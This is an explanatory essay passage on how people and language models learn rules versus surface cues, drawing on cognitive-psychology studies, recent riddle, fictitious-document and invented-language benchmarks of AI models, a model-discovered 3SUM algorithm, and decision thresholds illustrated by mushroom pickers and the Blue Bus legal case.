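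Herzog and Goldwater found no link. They gave each person five tasks that can separate rule learning from exemplar learning, and three tests of working memory. In one of the five tasks, participants learned which made-up words named animals and which named plants. All the animal names ended in *k* and all the plant names in *t*. After learning that "lonsink" was an animal, participants had to classify "lonsint". Someone who had noticed the endings would call it a plant, while someone going by its resemblance to "lonsink" would call it an animal. On this task, 20 participants were rule learners and 60 were exemplar learners.

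People who found the rule in one task were somewhat more likely to find it in others. The correlation between the function task and a task with pairs of shapes was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between working memory and the general tendency to find rules was 0.03. Herzog and Goldwater are confident that this tendency is distinct from working memory, but less confident that the two are unrelated. That caution seems right, because there were fewer than 100 participants.

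One of their tasks, in which participants predict which foods cause an allergic reaction, fitted poorly with the rest. If two foods each cause a reaction on their own, eating them together does not, and if neither does, the combination does. *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning* (2018) used a similar task with a picture of a spider in place of the allergic reaction. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning, memory and similar abilities were better at applying this "opposites" rule to new pairs. But they also improved more from one set of problems to the next when there was no simple rule to carry over, so at least part of their advantage must come from something other than finding rules, such as paying more attention to combinations.

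The tendency seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Learning Introductory Biology* classified 67 students by the function task and compared their exam results. The two groups did about equally well on questions about material they had studied, but the rule learners did better on questions that required applying it to something new, even after the researchers allowed for general ability.

Calling these groups "strategies" may be misleading, because many exemplar learners wanted a rule and didn't find one. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 people about the shapes task, 22 said they had looked for a rule and found it, and 17 said they had looked but failed. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, also found no link between students' type on the function task and whether they reported studying for deep understanding or for memorisation.

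Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, argue that people can know the shape of a function and still extend it badly, so a test of extrapolation can miss what they have learned. Their participants predicted the size of a bacteria culture that declined faster and faster. In the first problem, the last practised value was 1,076 bacteria. By the end of the test the right answer had fallen to 194, but a straight line through the last two practised points gives about 650. Of the people whose predictions suggested such a straight line, 67 percent picked the correct kind of curve from a set of pictures, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

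In a second experiment, some people typed their predictions and others drew them on a grid. Only 19 percent of those who typed counted as rule learners on this problem, against about half of those who drew. But when Said and Fischer applied a stricter standard, requiring every part of the drawn curve to get steadily steeper, the share among those who drew fell to 20 percent. So their first experiment is better evidence that the usual test misses people who have partly understood the function.

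### Letters from a hidden grammar

Arthur Reber argued in 1967 that people could absorb a rule without trying to and without knowing that they had. His experiments used an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of paths with a letter on each step. A string of letters is grammatical if someone could spell it by following the paths from the entrance to an exit. In a widely used grammar of this kind, MTTV and VXVRXVT are grammatical, but MXVT is not.

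Participants first studied a set of grammatical strings, with no mention of a grammar. The experimenter then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. They did better than chance, though they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the abstract structure of the grammar.

The finding is solid, as Perruchet (2008) explains in *Implicit Learning*, but it has simpler explanations. A grammar makes some pairs of letters common and others impossible. For example, if X never follows M, anyone who senses which pairs are familiar can reject MXVT after two letters. In 1990, Perruchet and Pacteau trained one group on whole strings and another only on the pairs of letters that made them up. The second group could not learn how a whole string fits together, yet the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable.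 Later studies found that people also learn which letters start and end a string.

Another experiment contained a cue that its designers had not noticed. Participants did arithmetic with four-digit numbers that each included a single 3. They were then shown pairs of new numbers and asked which number in each pair they had seen before. They tended to choose the one with a 3, though they could not report anything about the digit, which suggested that they had learned the rule unconsciously. Wright and Burton showed in 1995 that people were partly just avoiding repeated digits, which are more common in numbers without a 3.

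If the digits other than the 3 are random, someone who rejects numbers with repeated digits, and guesses when that doesn't settle it, will choose the number with a 3 about 62 percent of the time without ever noticing the 3. About 31 percent of numbers with a single 3 repeat a digit, because only three places are left to fill from the other nine digits. Numbers with no 3 have four places to fill from those nine digits, and about 54 percent of them repeat one.

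Reber's strongest evidence came from changing the letters. If M always becomes C and X always becomes P, for example, familiar letter pairs no longer help, but the grammar's structure stays the same. People trained on the old letters still did better than chance at judging the new strings. Reber took this to show that their knowledge was abstract.

The transfer effect is small. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, put typical scores at 55 to 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. They also point out that few studies had tested untrained people, and that in some that did, those people scored 56 or 57 percent. One researcher suspected that some grammatical strings in his study looked familiar from outside the experiment, since they included MTV. Redington and Chater still think the transfer is probably real, because it also appeared in better-controlled studies.

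Even a real effect would not show that people had learned the grammar. In one standard set of strings, the first two letters of a grammatical string are always different. A person who noticed only this would score 58 percent, whatever the letters were. Redington and Chater also built simple models that stored only pairs and triples of letters and tried to match them to the new letters. These models did considerably better than people do.

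Perruchet reaches a similar conclusion from studies of repetition. Seven-month-old babies who have heard words like "gatiti" and "linana" can tell "wofefe", which has the same pattern, from "wofewo", which doesn't. To do this, they must detect that the last two syllables are the same, whatever those syllables are. This is a very limited kind of abstraction, and adults seem to need little more to succeed in the transfer studies. People also usually do worse with new letters than with the old ones, which would be odd if they had learned a rule that doesn't depend on particular letters.

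Most people can learn the abstract rules of an artificial grammar when told to look for them. Reber's claim that people also learn such rules without being aware of it is in doubt, though some researchers still defend it. As Perruchet admits, no experiment could prove that such learning never happens.

### Do rules and similarity differ in kind?

If abstract knowledge can be knowledge of repetitions, and familiar fragments can produce answers that look rule-governed, rules and similarity may not be different. Hahn and Chater show that each can imitate the other. A procedure for measuring similarity is itself a kind of rule. For any rule, we can also define two problems as similar if the rule gives them the same answer, and judging by similarity then gives the same results as following the rule.

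That argument is artificial, but Hahn and Chater also give a realistic case. Psychologists have taught people to classify imaginary animals by a rule of the form "at least two of long legs, angular body and spots". People could give the same answers by comparing each animal with a typical member of the category and accepting it if it is similar enough. The information-integration category described earlier has the same form, "at least two of blue, red and double". Some researchers treat this kind of category as a rule, while others use it as the standard example of a category that people cannot learn by rule.

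Hahn and Chater try to preserve the distinction between rules and similarity by looking at how people use stored knowledge, since the same knowledge can serve as a rule or as a basis for comparison. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a new monkey, or can guess by similarity that gorillas like bananas too. Clear cases of the two differ in two ways. A rule applies only if the new item meets its condition completely, while similarity comes in degrees. A rule also leaves out most of the item's details, while a remembered example is about as detailed as the new item. Combining these two differences gives four possibilities.

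| | The stored knowledge is more general than the new item | The stored knowledge is as detailed as the new item |
|---|---|---|
| It must match completely | Rule: anything furry that barks is a dog | Memory bank: this is exactly the animal I saw before |
| It can match partly | Prototype: this has most of the features of a dog | Similarity: this looks like the neighbour's dog |

This seems to describe what goes on in someone's head well, but it is difficult to apply from outside. A person could learn the "at least two of three" category as a rule, by counting features, or as a prototype, by judging closeness, and would give the same answers either way. Hahn and Chater accept that many experiments are less conclusive than the experimenters thought, and they hope that several kinds of evidence will support the same conclusion.

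People may also use a rule and their memory of earlier examples at the same time. In some experiments, participants who knew the correct rule from the start still classified new items partly by their resemblance to old ones.

The distinction also leaves out whether a procedure is correct, since even "take the smaller digit from the larger" belongs in the rule box.

### What physicists see in a problem

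In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested more directly whether people notice what determines the answer. They gave people 24 problems from a physics textbook and asked them to group the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course.

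Novices and experts sorted the physics problems into about the same number of piles. Novices grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on ramps or springs. Experts grouped problems that called for the same physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even if one was about a ramp and another about a spring.

A simple example shows why the experts' piles are more useful. Suppose a block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 5 metres high, and a pendulum is released 5 metres above its lowest point. In both cases, the energy of height turns into energy of motion, so the top speed is √(2*gh*), where *g* is the strength of gravity and *h* is the height. Both reach about 9.9 metres per second. Finding the friction needed to hold a block still on a similar ramp looks like the first problem, but the solution starts by balancing forces.

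The study tested only sixteen people, and a follow-up with specially written problems tested only a handful. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *Rigging the Deck*, report that attempts to repeat the study have often failed because the result is highly sensitive to the choice of problems. When they had experts and novices sort a much larger collection, they found that a surprisingly small set was enough to distinguish the groups if the problems were easy, came from many different chapters and needed different methods. With a less suitable set, the difference could be hard to find.

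The study gives good reason to think that experts can sort problems by structure when the problems allow it. They did this quickly, before working anything out, which looks more like recognition than calculation. But the study does not establish that beginners always sort by surface features and experts always sort by structure.

### When a pattern deserves trust

Solving a problem with rules also requires recognising which rule applies. A physicist who knows the law of conservation of energy still has to recognise that a question about a pendulum is a question about energy. A second rule for choosing the first would not fully remove this need, because the physicist would also have to recognise when to apply the second rule.

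In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Howard Margolis argues that judgement is basically pattern recognition. He distinguishes "seeing that" something is so from "reasoning why" it is so, and holds that the seeing usually comes first. On this view, being rational mostly means having good patterns, and explicit reasoning plays a smaller part than people think.

A lot of this is true of how experts work, but people still need rules. Someone who has never seen 5,283 − 1,947 can still work out that the answer is 3,336. Each step may be a familiar fact, such as 13 − 7 = 6, but the whole answer comes out right only if the person also borrows in the right places.

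The best evidence for trained intuition comes from people who have to act fast. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders seldom compared plans. They usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plan that suited it, and imagined how it would go. Experienced nurses have spotted infections in premature babies before blood tests came back, sometimes without being able to say what they had noticed. Daniel Kahneman, however, spent much of his career documenting confident judgements that were wrong.

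The two set out to find where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough that there are reliable signs of what is going to happen.
- The expert must have had a real chance to learn those signs, through long practice with adequate feedback.

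Chess, nursing and firefighting largely meet these conditions, but picking individual stocks and long-range political forecasting do not, so experience in those two fields may bring confidence without much skill. The environment can involve a lot of chance, as in poker, where the odds are stable and a good player can learn them. Kahneman and Klein also warn against judging an intuition by how sure the expert feels, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

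Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. He had years of practice and prompt results, but the results only seemed to confirm a skill he didn't have.

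A pattern learned in a regular environment with accurate feedback can still fail elsewhere. Subtraction worksheets without borrowing meet both conditions, but a pattern learned from them may fail on problems that require borrowing. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help us judge whether an expert's patterns suit the environment in which they were learned, so a change in that environment is a reason to check them again.

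## What happens when the problem changes

How much a learner's accuracy drops when the problems change depends on the kind of change and on whether the learner is using a rule or a pattern.

### Three kinds of change

Sometimes the cue disappears while the rule still applies, as happened with Clever Hans when his questioner stood out of sight. A learner who knows the rule answers as before, but one who relies on the cue has to guess, use another cue or give no answer, so accuracy drops to roughly chance.

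Sometimes the cue stays while the right answer changes, as when a teacher replaces 58 − 32 with 52 − 38. The cue then leads a learner who relies on it to a wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. A pupil who guesses among four options still gets about a quarter of them right, but a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets every borrowing sum wrong, and has no warning because the new sums look like the old ones.

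Problems can also fall outside the familiar range, where even a learner who knows the rule may do worse. Suppose a child who can borrow makes a mistake in 3 percent of columns. The child will get about 94 percent of two-digit subtractions right, but only about 74 percent of ten-digit ones, because they have more columns. The accuracy of the pupil who never borrows falls much further, since only about one ten-digit subtraction in 200 needs no borrowing if the last nine columns contain random digits. A learner who relies on a memorised table has no answer for a new number, while people who continued Herzog and Goldwater's V-shaped function as a zigzag had an answer for every number but were usually wrong.

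### What a mixture of rule and cue loses

Few learners rely entirely on a rule or entirely on a cue. Suppose a learner answers a share *w* of the problems from the cue and works out the rest by the rule. If the cue is right a fraction *c* of the time, and the rule as this learner carries it out is right a fraction *r* of the time, then:

accuracy = *w*·*c* + (1 − *w*)·*r*

The table uses the beginner from the 95-against-90 example, for whom *r* is 0.90 and *c* starts at 0.95. If the cue disappears and the beginner guesses between two answers, *c* falls to 0.50. If the cue stays but always points to the wrong answer, *c* falls to 0.

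| Share of problems answered from the cue | Cue right 95% of the time | Cue right 50% of the time | Cue always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 92.5% | 70% | 45% |
| All | 95% | 50% | 0% |

Learners who rely more on the cue score higher before the change and lower afterwards. Each learner's score drops by *w* times the fall in *c*, so someone who answers half the problems from the cue loses half as much as someone who answers all of them from it.

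The calculation assumes that *w* and *r* stay the same. A learner who notices that the cue has stopped working can switch to the rule, which lowers *w* and reduces the drop in marks. Unfamiliar or longer problems can also lower *r*, as they did for the child with ten-digit sums. A drop in marks is therefore not enough to show that a learner was using a cue. A score of 70 percent could come from the even mixture in the table, or from someone who always uses the rule but applies it correctly only 70 percent of the time.

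### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is the day after Sunday. But the question still looks like a riddle, and riddles usually need a trick.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by taking riddles from the internet and changing a few words to remove the trick. They asked each of nine language models every question ten times, requesting one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six questions each, three original and three altered, to answer on paper with no time limit. Another AI model marked the models' answers, and its marks agreed closely with a human marker's on a sample of 240.

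| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Across both kinds of question, the models got 67.9 percent right and the people 65.8 percent, so an overall score would have made them look alike. But all nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. These figures count any answer that logically solves the problem. When the researchers accepted only the intended answers, the people's scores on the two kinds of question fell to 36.7 and 77.4 percent, but people and models still differed in the same way.

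The formula helps explain the models' average. They looked for a trick in 49.7 percent of the altered riddles, so *w* was about a half, and doing so accounted for 90.8 percent of their errors. From these figures we can work out that they were right about 10 percent of the time when they looked for a trick (a few trick answers still work) and about 91 percent of the time when they took the question literally. Most of their errors were therefore on easy problems that they would probably have solved by taking them literally.

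Memory contributed to this. In a separate test, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the odds of a right answer by 43 percent on the original and lowered them by 24 percent on the twin.

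But remembering a riddle did not always lead a model to use the remembered answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, yet on the altered versions Claude looked for a trick about 78 percent of the time and Gemini about 3 percent.

The scores for people and models are not fully comparable. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but these made up only 8 of 600 answers. Few of the people therefore had a remembered solution that could mislead them, while the models had many. People who collect riddles might get different results. Many of the altered questions also still end with "How is that possible?", which in ordinary conversation implies that something needs explaining. A few are odd, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", where the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with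 keys.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is a reasonable bet, since nearly all questions of this form have one. They reply that the models are going by how the question looks, whatever we call it. Their reply seems right, and it is compatible with the objection, since a reasonable bet can fail when the problems change.

The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, the mode in which a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, so the results describe quick answers. Gemini's 86 percent shows that a model can answer quickly without following the cue. It is still unknown how newer models would do, or how much these nine would improve with extended reasoning.

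### Documents about things that do not exist

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested how well models answer questions about a text when its familiar details are replaced. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by changing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the relations between them. If an article listed 14 casualties (9 injured and 5 dead), the invented numbers also had to add up. Most questions could be answered from the document alone, and for the rest the right response was that it did not contain enough information. A model that worked entirely from the text should have done equally well on the real and fictitious versions.

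All nine models in this study did worse when real details were replaced with fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the most accurate model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent across all questions, so its error rate rose from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

The errors give little support to the obvious explanation that the models had been skipping the document and recalling the real facts. If they had, their wrong answers about the fictitious documents should often have been the right answers about the real ones, but this was true of only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions. In the riddle study, by contrast, about nine errors in ten were the kind that the cue would produce.

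Familiarity must therefore help in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not identify. A model may keep track of people and places more easily when it already has information about them. In terms of the formula, the invented details seem to have lowered *r*, the accuracy with which the models carried out a sound procedure, more than they revealed a large *w*.

The researchers also replaced only some of the details with invented ones. Accuracy fell as their share rose towards a half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A half-invented document keeps some famous names but attaches them to facts that conflict with what the model learned in training. This fits the earlier comparison, since a cue that stays and misleads does more harm than one that disappears.

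Extended reasoning did not remove the difference between real and fictitious documents. A version of the OLMo 3 model trained to reason at length scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so the gap widened by 2.4 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at the highest, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Longer reasoning might help more with riddles, where the main error is choosing the wrong approach, but these results are a reason not to assume that.

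### Languages described only in words

The models in these two studies had to choose a procedure. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described the procedure in words and tested whether models could follow it when familiar patterns of language favored a different answer. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. People often use it for the view that language models only recombine words according to how often they occur together.

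The researchers invented rules for strange languages and gave the models no examples of the output they wanted. They collected 50 answers for each rule from each of five setups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with extended reasoning, and Qwen without it.

One test used pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but requested an ordinary English story, while others requested a story in a language built from them. If the models had only been repeating the prompt, both kinds of story would have contained many rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, rare pairs typically made up 0.2 percent of letter pairs in the English stories and 57 percent in the others. The share of rare pairs did not differ reliably between Llama's two kinds of story.

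In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb. Verbs that occur close together are usually related in meaning, and the models tended to add related ones. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb must be unrelated, all the models chose verbs further from the original meaning.

The hardest tests involved translation between two invented languages, with 15 or more requirements at once. In one pair of languages, the endings changed their meanings:

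| Tense | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong, because a past-tense verb ending in -qw must end in -jx after translation. All five set-ups came closer to the right translation than random strings did, and Qwen with extended reasoning sometimes produced it exactly.

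Scores dropped sharply when the translation had to use numbers and punctuation marks instead of letters. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, Qwen with extended reasoning typically scored 0.65. All other set-ups, including Qwen without extended reasoning, scored about 0.06 or lower, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. How well the models followed a stated rule thus depended heavily on how familiar its symbols were.

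Zimmerman and colleagues present these results as proof that such rule-following exists, but do not claim that models understand as people do. The exact translations support this limited claim well. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. But following a rule written in the prompt is different from having learned it from examples. The pupil who never borrows might well follow written instructions for borrowing, then return to the old method once the instructions are gone.

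### A new proof

Mathematics has problems that are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because nobody knows the answer. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published in October, answered two of these. Both concern how fast a computer can solve a standard problem.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant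 factors, the new 3SUM algorithm takes about 1 percent fewer steps for a list of a million numbers, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the central algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result.

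The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The full product has *N*² entries, but suppose we want only *N*²/√*D* of them. Each entry takes about *D* steps, so computing the ones we want one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps. The best methods for the full product take slightly more than *N*² steps. The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063, which is fewer steps than the full product has entries. It adapts a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other multiplication methods and failed.

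Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind. They meant this as evidence that the table problem was hard, since a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to the other two. Once the model found a fast solution, the same conversions produced the new algorithms.

The method also carried over to other problems. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of computing only the wanted results but replaces the table multiplication with something simpler. This version also works when five, seven or any larger odd number of values must add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open whether that was possible.

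This history disproves the claim that language models can only return answers people have already written, or close variants of them. Nobody had written this algorithm before, and experts had expected the opposite result. The algorithm is also a rule in the strict sense, because the proof covers every list of whole numbers within a stated size limit. An Anthropic model later confirmed the main results in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

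The discovery is much weaker evidence about how the same system answers other questions. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on the process that produced it, so checking the proof does not reveal that process. The discovery shows that a model's *r* can be high on a very hard problem when the model has a lot of time, but it gives no estimate of *w*, the share of ordinary questions that the model answers from a cue. The models in the riddle study answered without extended reasoning and had one sentence to explain their answers, and even a very good mathematician might get a riddle wrong under those conditions.

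A discovery also needs only one successful attempt, while everyday reliability depends on how the typical attempt turns out. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and a checker can recognise it. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having found a proof is over 99 percent. Someone who asks the same system a single question gets only one attempt. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe one session rather than thousands, but a session that long leaves plenty of room to try ideas and drop them.

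### Errors that people and models share

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether models match patterns while people reason about everyday situations, as the riddle results might suggest. They gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The stove doesn't affect coffee on a table, and 79 percent of people chose "colder". With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1 percent chose "colder".

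Questions about directions showed a smaller effect of the same kind. If Chicago or a nearby painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People got 64 percent of such questions right when they were about cities and other distant things, and 58 percent when they were about nearby things. Across all the questions, they got 71 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

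Carelessness does not fully explain the errors. In a second group, people tended to repeat their mistakes when the same question came up again, and some wrote justifications for them. The questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models. Gemma 4 12B's scores across the question types had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. Stronger models made fewer mistakes than people and resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent.

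Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to relations, such as whether the painting was north or south of Ali, and others to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

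They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They accept that people can also represent abstract relations, since someone who gets the painting wrong can stop, think and see the mistake.

The behavioural evidence is good, but the conclusion about people goes further than that evidence supports. The researchers could inspect only the models, and two learners can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The stew question may also measure something other than reasoning. Over 99 percent of people chose the "wrong" answer, perhaps because they understood the story differently from how the researchers intended. A reader could easily assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

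Even so, the results weaken the common argument that a model is only matching patterns if it solves one version of a problem and fails another with the same structure. By that standard, the people in this study were only matching patterns too. An error that depends on irrelevant content is evidence that the content influenced the answer, but it does not show that the learner lacks the rule or that only machines work this way.

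People may still rely less than models on familiar content. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught both a made-up verb, "blorked", using only active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___." Both had to learn which nouns belonged in each blank. Wilson and Frank then tested them on passive sentences, where the nouns change places. In one experiment, white things always blorked red things, a pattern that fits no existing English verb. People showed no reliable loss of accuracy on the passive sentences, but the models did much worse on them than on active ones. The models succeeded only when the verb could have a familiar kind of meaning, as when people blorked drinks.

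Here the familiar meaning disappeared while the grammatical rule still applied, and people did better than the models. But Wilson and Frank tested only small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, so larger ones might also manage without a familiar meaning.

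## What happens when the stakes rise

A method that is right 95 percent of the time may be good enough for predicting rain but not for choosing wild mushrooms to eat. When more depends on an answer, we need to be surer of it before we act. The answer may also be harder to get right, because people often do worse under pressure.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose someone has to decide whether to act on an answer. If the answer is right, acting brings a gain *B*. If it is wrong, acting brings a loss *L*. Doing nothing brings neither. If the probability that the answer is right is *p*, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only when

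*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

| Size of the loss | Probability of being right must exceed |
|---|---|
| Same as the gain | 50% |
| 10 times the gain | 90.9% |
| 100 times the gain | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times the gain | 99.9% |

Suppose a mushroom picker is right 95 percent of the time when calling a mushroom edible, and a poisoning is 100 times as bad as a meal is good. If a good meal is worth *B*, the expected value of eating the mushroom is 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 100*B*, or about −4*B*. The picker should leave it alone, even though it is very probably edible.

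Often the picker has a third option, which is to check. Suppose an expert can identify any mushroom for a fee *C*. Asking the expert and eating only the edible mushrooms is worth 0.95*B* − *C*, so the picker should pay any fee below 0.95*B*. If the worst outcome were a stomach ache as bad as the meal is good, eating without asking would be worth 0.90*B*, and the advice would add only 0.05*B*. The picker is equally skilled in both cases, but a substantial fee is justified only for the more dangerous mushrooms.

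The formula requires the probability that this particular answer is right. A past record estimates that probability well only if the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Two methods with the same accuracy can make errors on different cases. Imagine two pickers who each sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous with 95 percent accuracy. One knows every species but slips on a random 5 percent of the mushrooms. The other always mistakes one poisonous species for an edible one, and that species makes up 5 percent of the mushrooms in the wood.

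Suppose each picker judges every mushroom three times and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three judgements are wrong. If the first picker's slips are independent, the probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. The second picker gives the same wrong answer all three times, so that picker's error rate stays at 5 percent.

| | Judging once | Majority of three | Majority of three, if the confusing species grows to 40% of mushrooms |
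|---|---|---|---|
| Picker who slips at random | 5% wrong | 0.7% wrong | 0.7% wrong |
| Picker who mistakes one species | 5% wrong | 5% wrong | 40% wrong |

When the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold is 99.0 percent. Looking repeatedly raises the first picker's accuracy from 95 to 99.3 percent, just above the threshold, but it can never raise the second picker's accuracy that far.

Most real methods make both kinds of error. Suppose a method always fails on a type that makes up 2 percent of cases and slips on about 3 percent of the others, for a total error rate of 5 percent. Taking the majority answer from three tries lowers the total to about 2.3 percent, but more tries cannot lower it below 2 percent.

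Independent checks are also hard to get. A tired picker who checks three times is tired each time, and three pickers who learned from the same faulty book will make the same mistake. Several networks trained on the Covid X-rays could also agree because they had all learned to recognise where the images came from.

Unlike random slips, systematic errors have the advantage of being predictable. Anyone who knows which species confuses the second picker can set those mushrooms aside and trust the picker on the rest, whatever the stakes. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a pupil never borrows can rely on the pupil's answer to every subtraction that doesn't require borrowing. But the pupil cannot pick out these problems alone, because noticing that the upper digit is too small is part of the borrowing step that the pupil's procedure lacks.

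### The Blue Bus case

A bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. An 80 percent probability seems enough, yet most people hesitate to hold the company liable. Vandenburgh points out that the figure doesn't even seem to justify ending the investigation, since a court should still look for witnesses.

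Low probability alone does not explain this hesitation. Suppose two companies in another city run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The probability is again 80 percent, but a verdict against the company with blue buses seems much more acceptable. The psychologist Gary Wells reported in 1992 that people who accepted the 80 percent figure in a case like the first were still reluctant to find the company liable.

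Always answering "Blue Bus" produces systematic errors. Over 100 such crashes, it is right about the 80 that the company caused and wrong about all 20 that others caused. Checking the company's share of the buses again doesn't improve the answer. Asking more witnesses does, since the majority of three independent witnesses would be right about 90 percent of the time. If Blue Bus sold half its buses to a rival, the method would be right in only 40 percent of crashes, but the witness would see as well as before.

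Philosophers have given several explanations of what the statistic lacks on its own. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a particular defendant needs a suitable causal connection to what happened. The company's 80 percent share of the city's buses lacks that connection because the bus involved didn't cause it, whereas that bus did cause the witness to say "blue".

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher appealed instead to *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. If another company's bus had caused the crash, Blue Bus would still have run 80 percent of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have blamed Blue Bus. The witness would probably have named the other company. Sensitivity captures this difference well, but it is too strict as a general condition on knowledge. In Ernest Sosa's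 example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. The person seems to know this, though they would believe it even if the bag had snagged on the way.

Safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, gives a better result in the chute case, because bags hardly ever snag. It also counts against the Blue Bus verdict, since the bus could easily have belonged to someone else. But safety depends on facts the court may not know. Suppose the other companies' drivers were all on strike that day, and nobody told the court. The verdict against Blue Bus is then safe, because no other bus could easily have caused the crash, but the court's reasons for it are no better than before.

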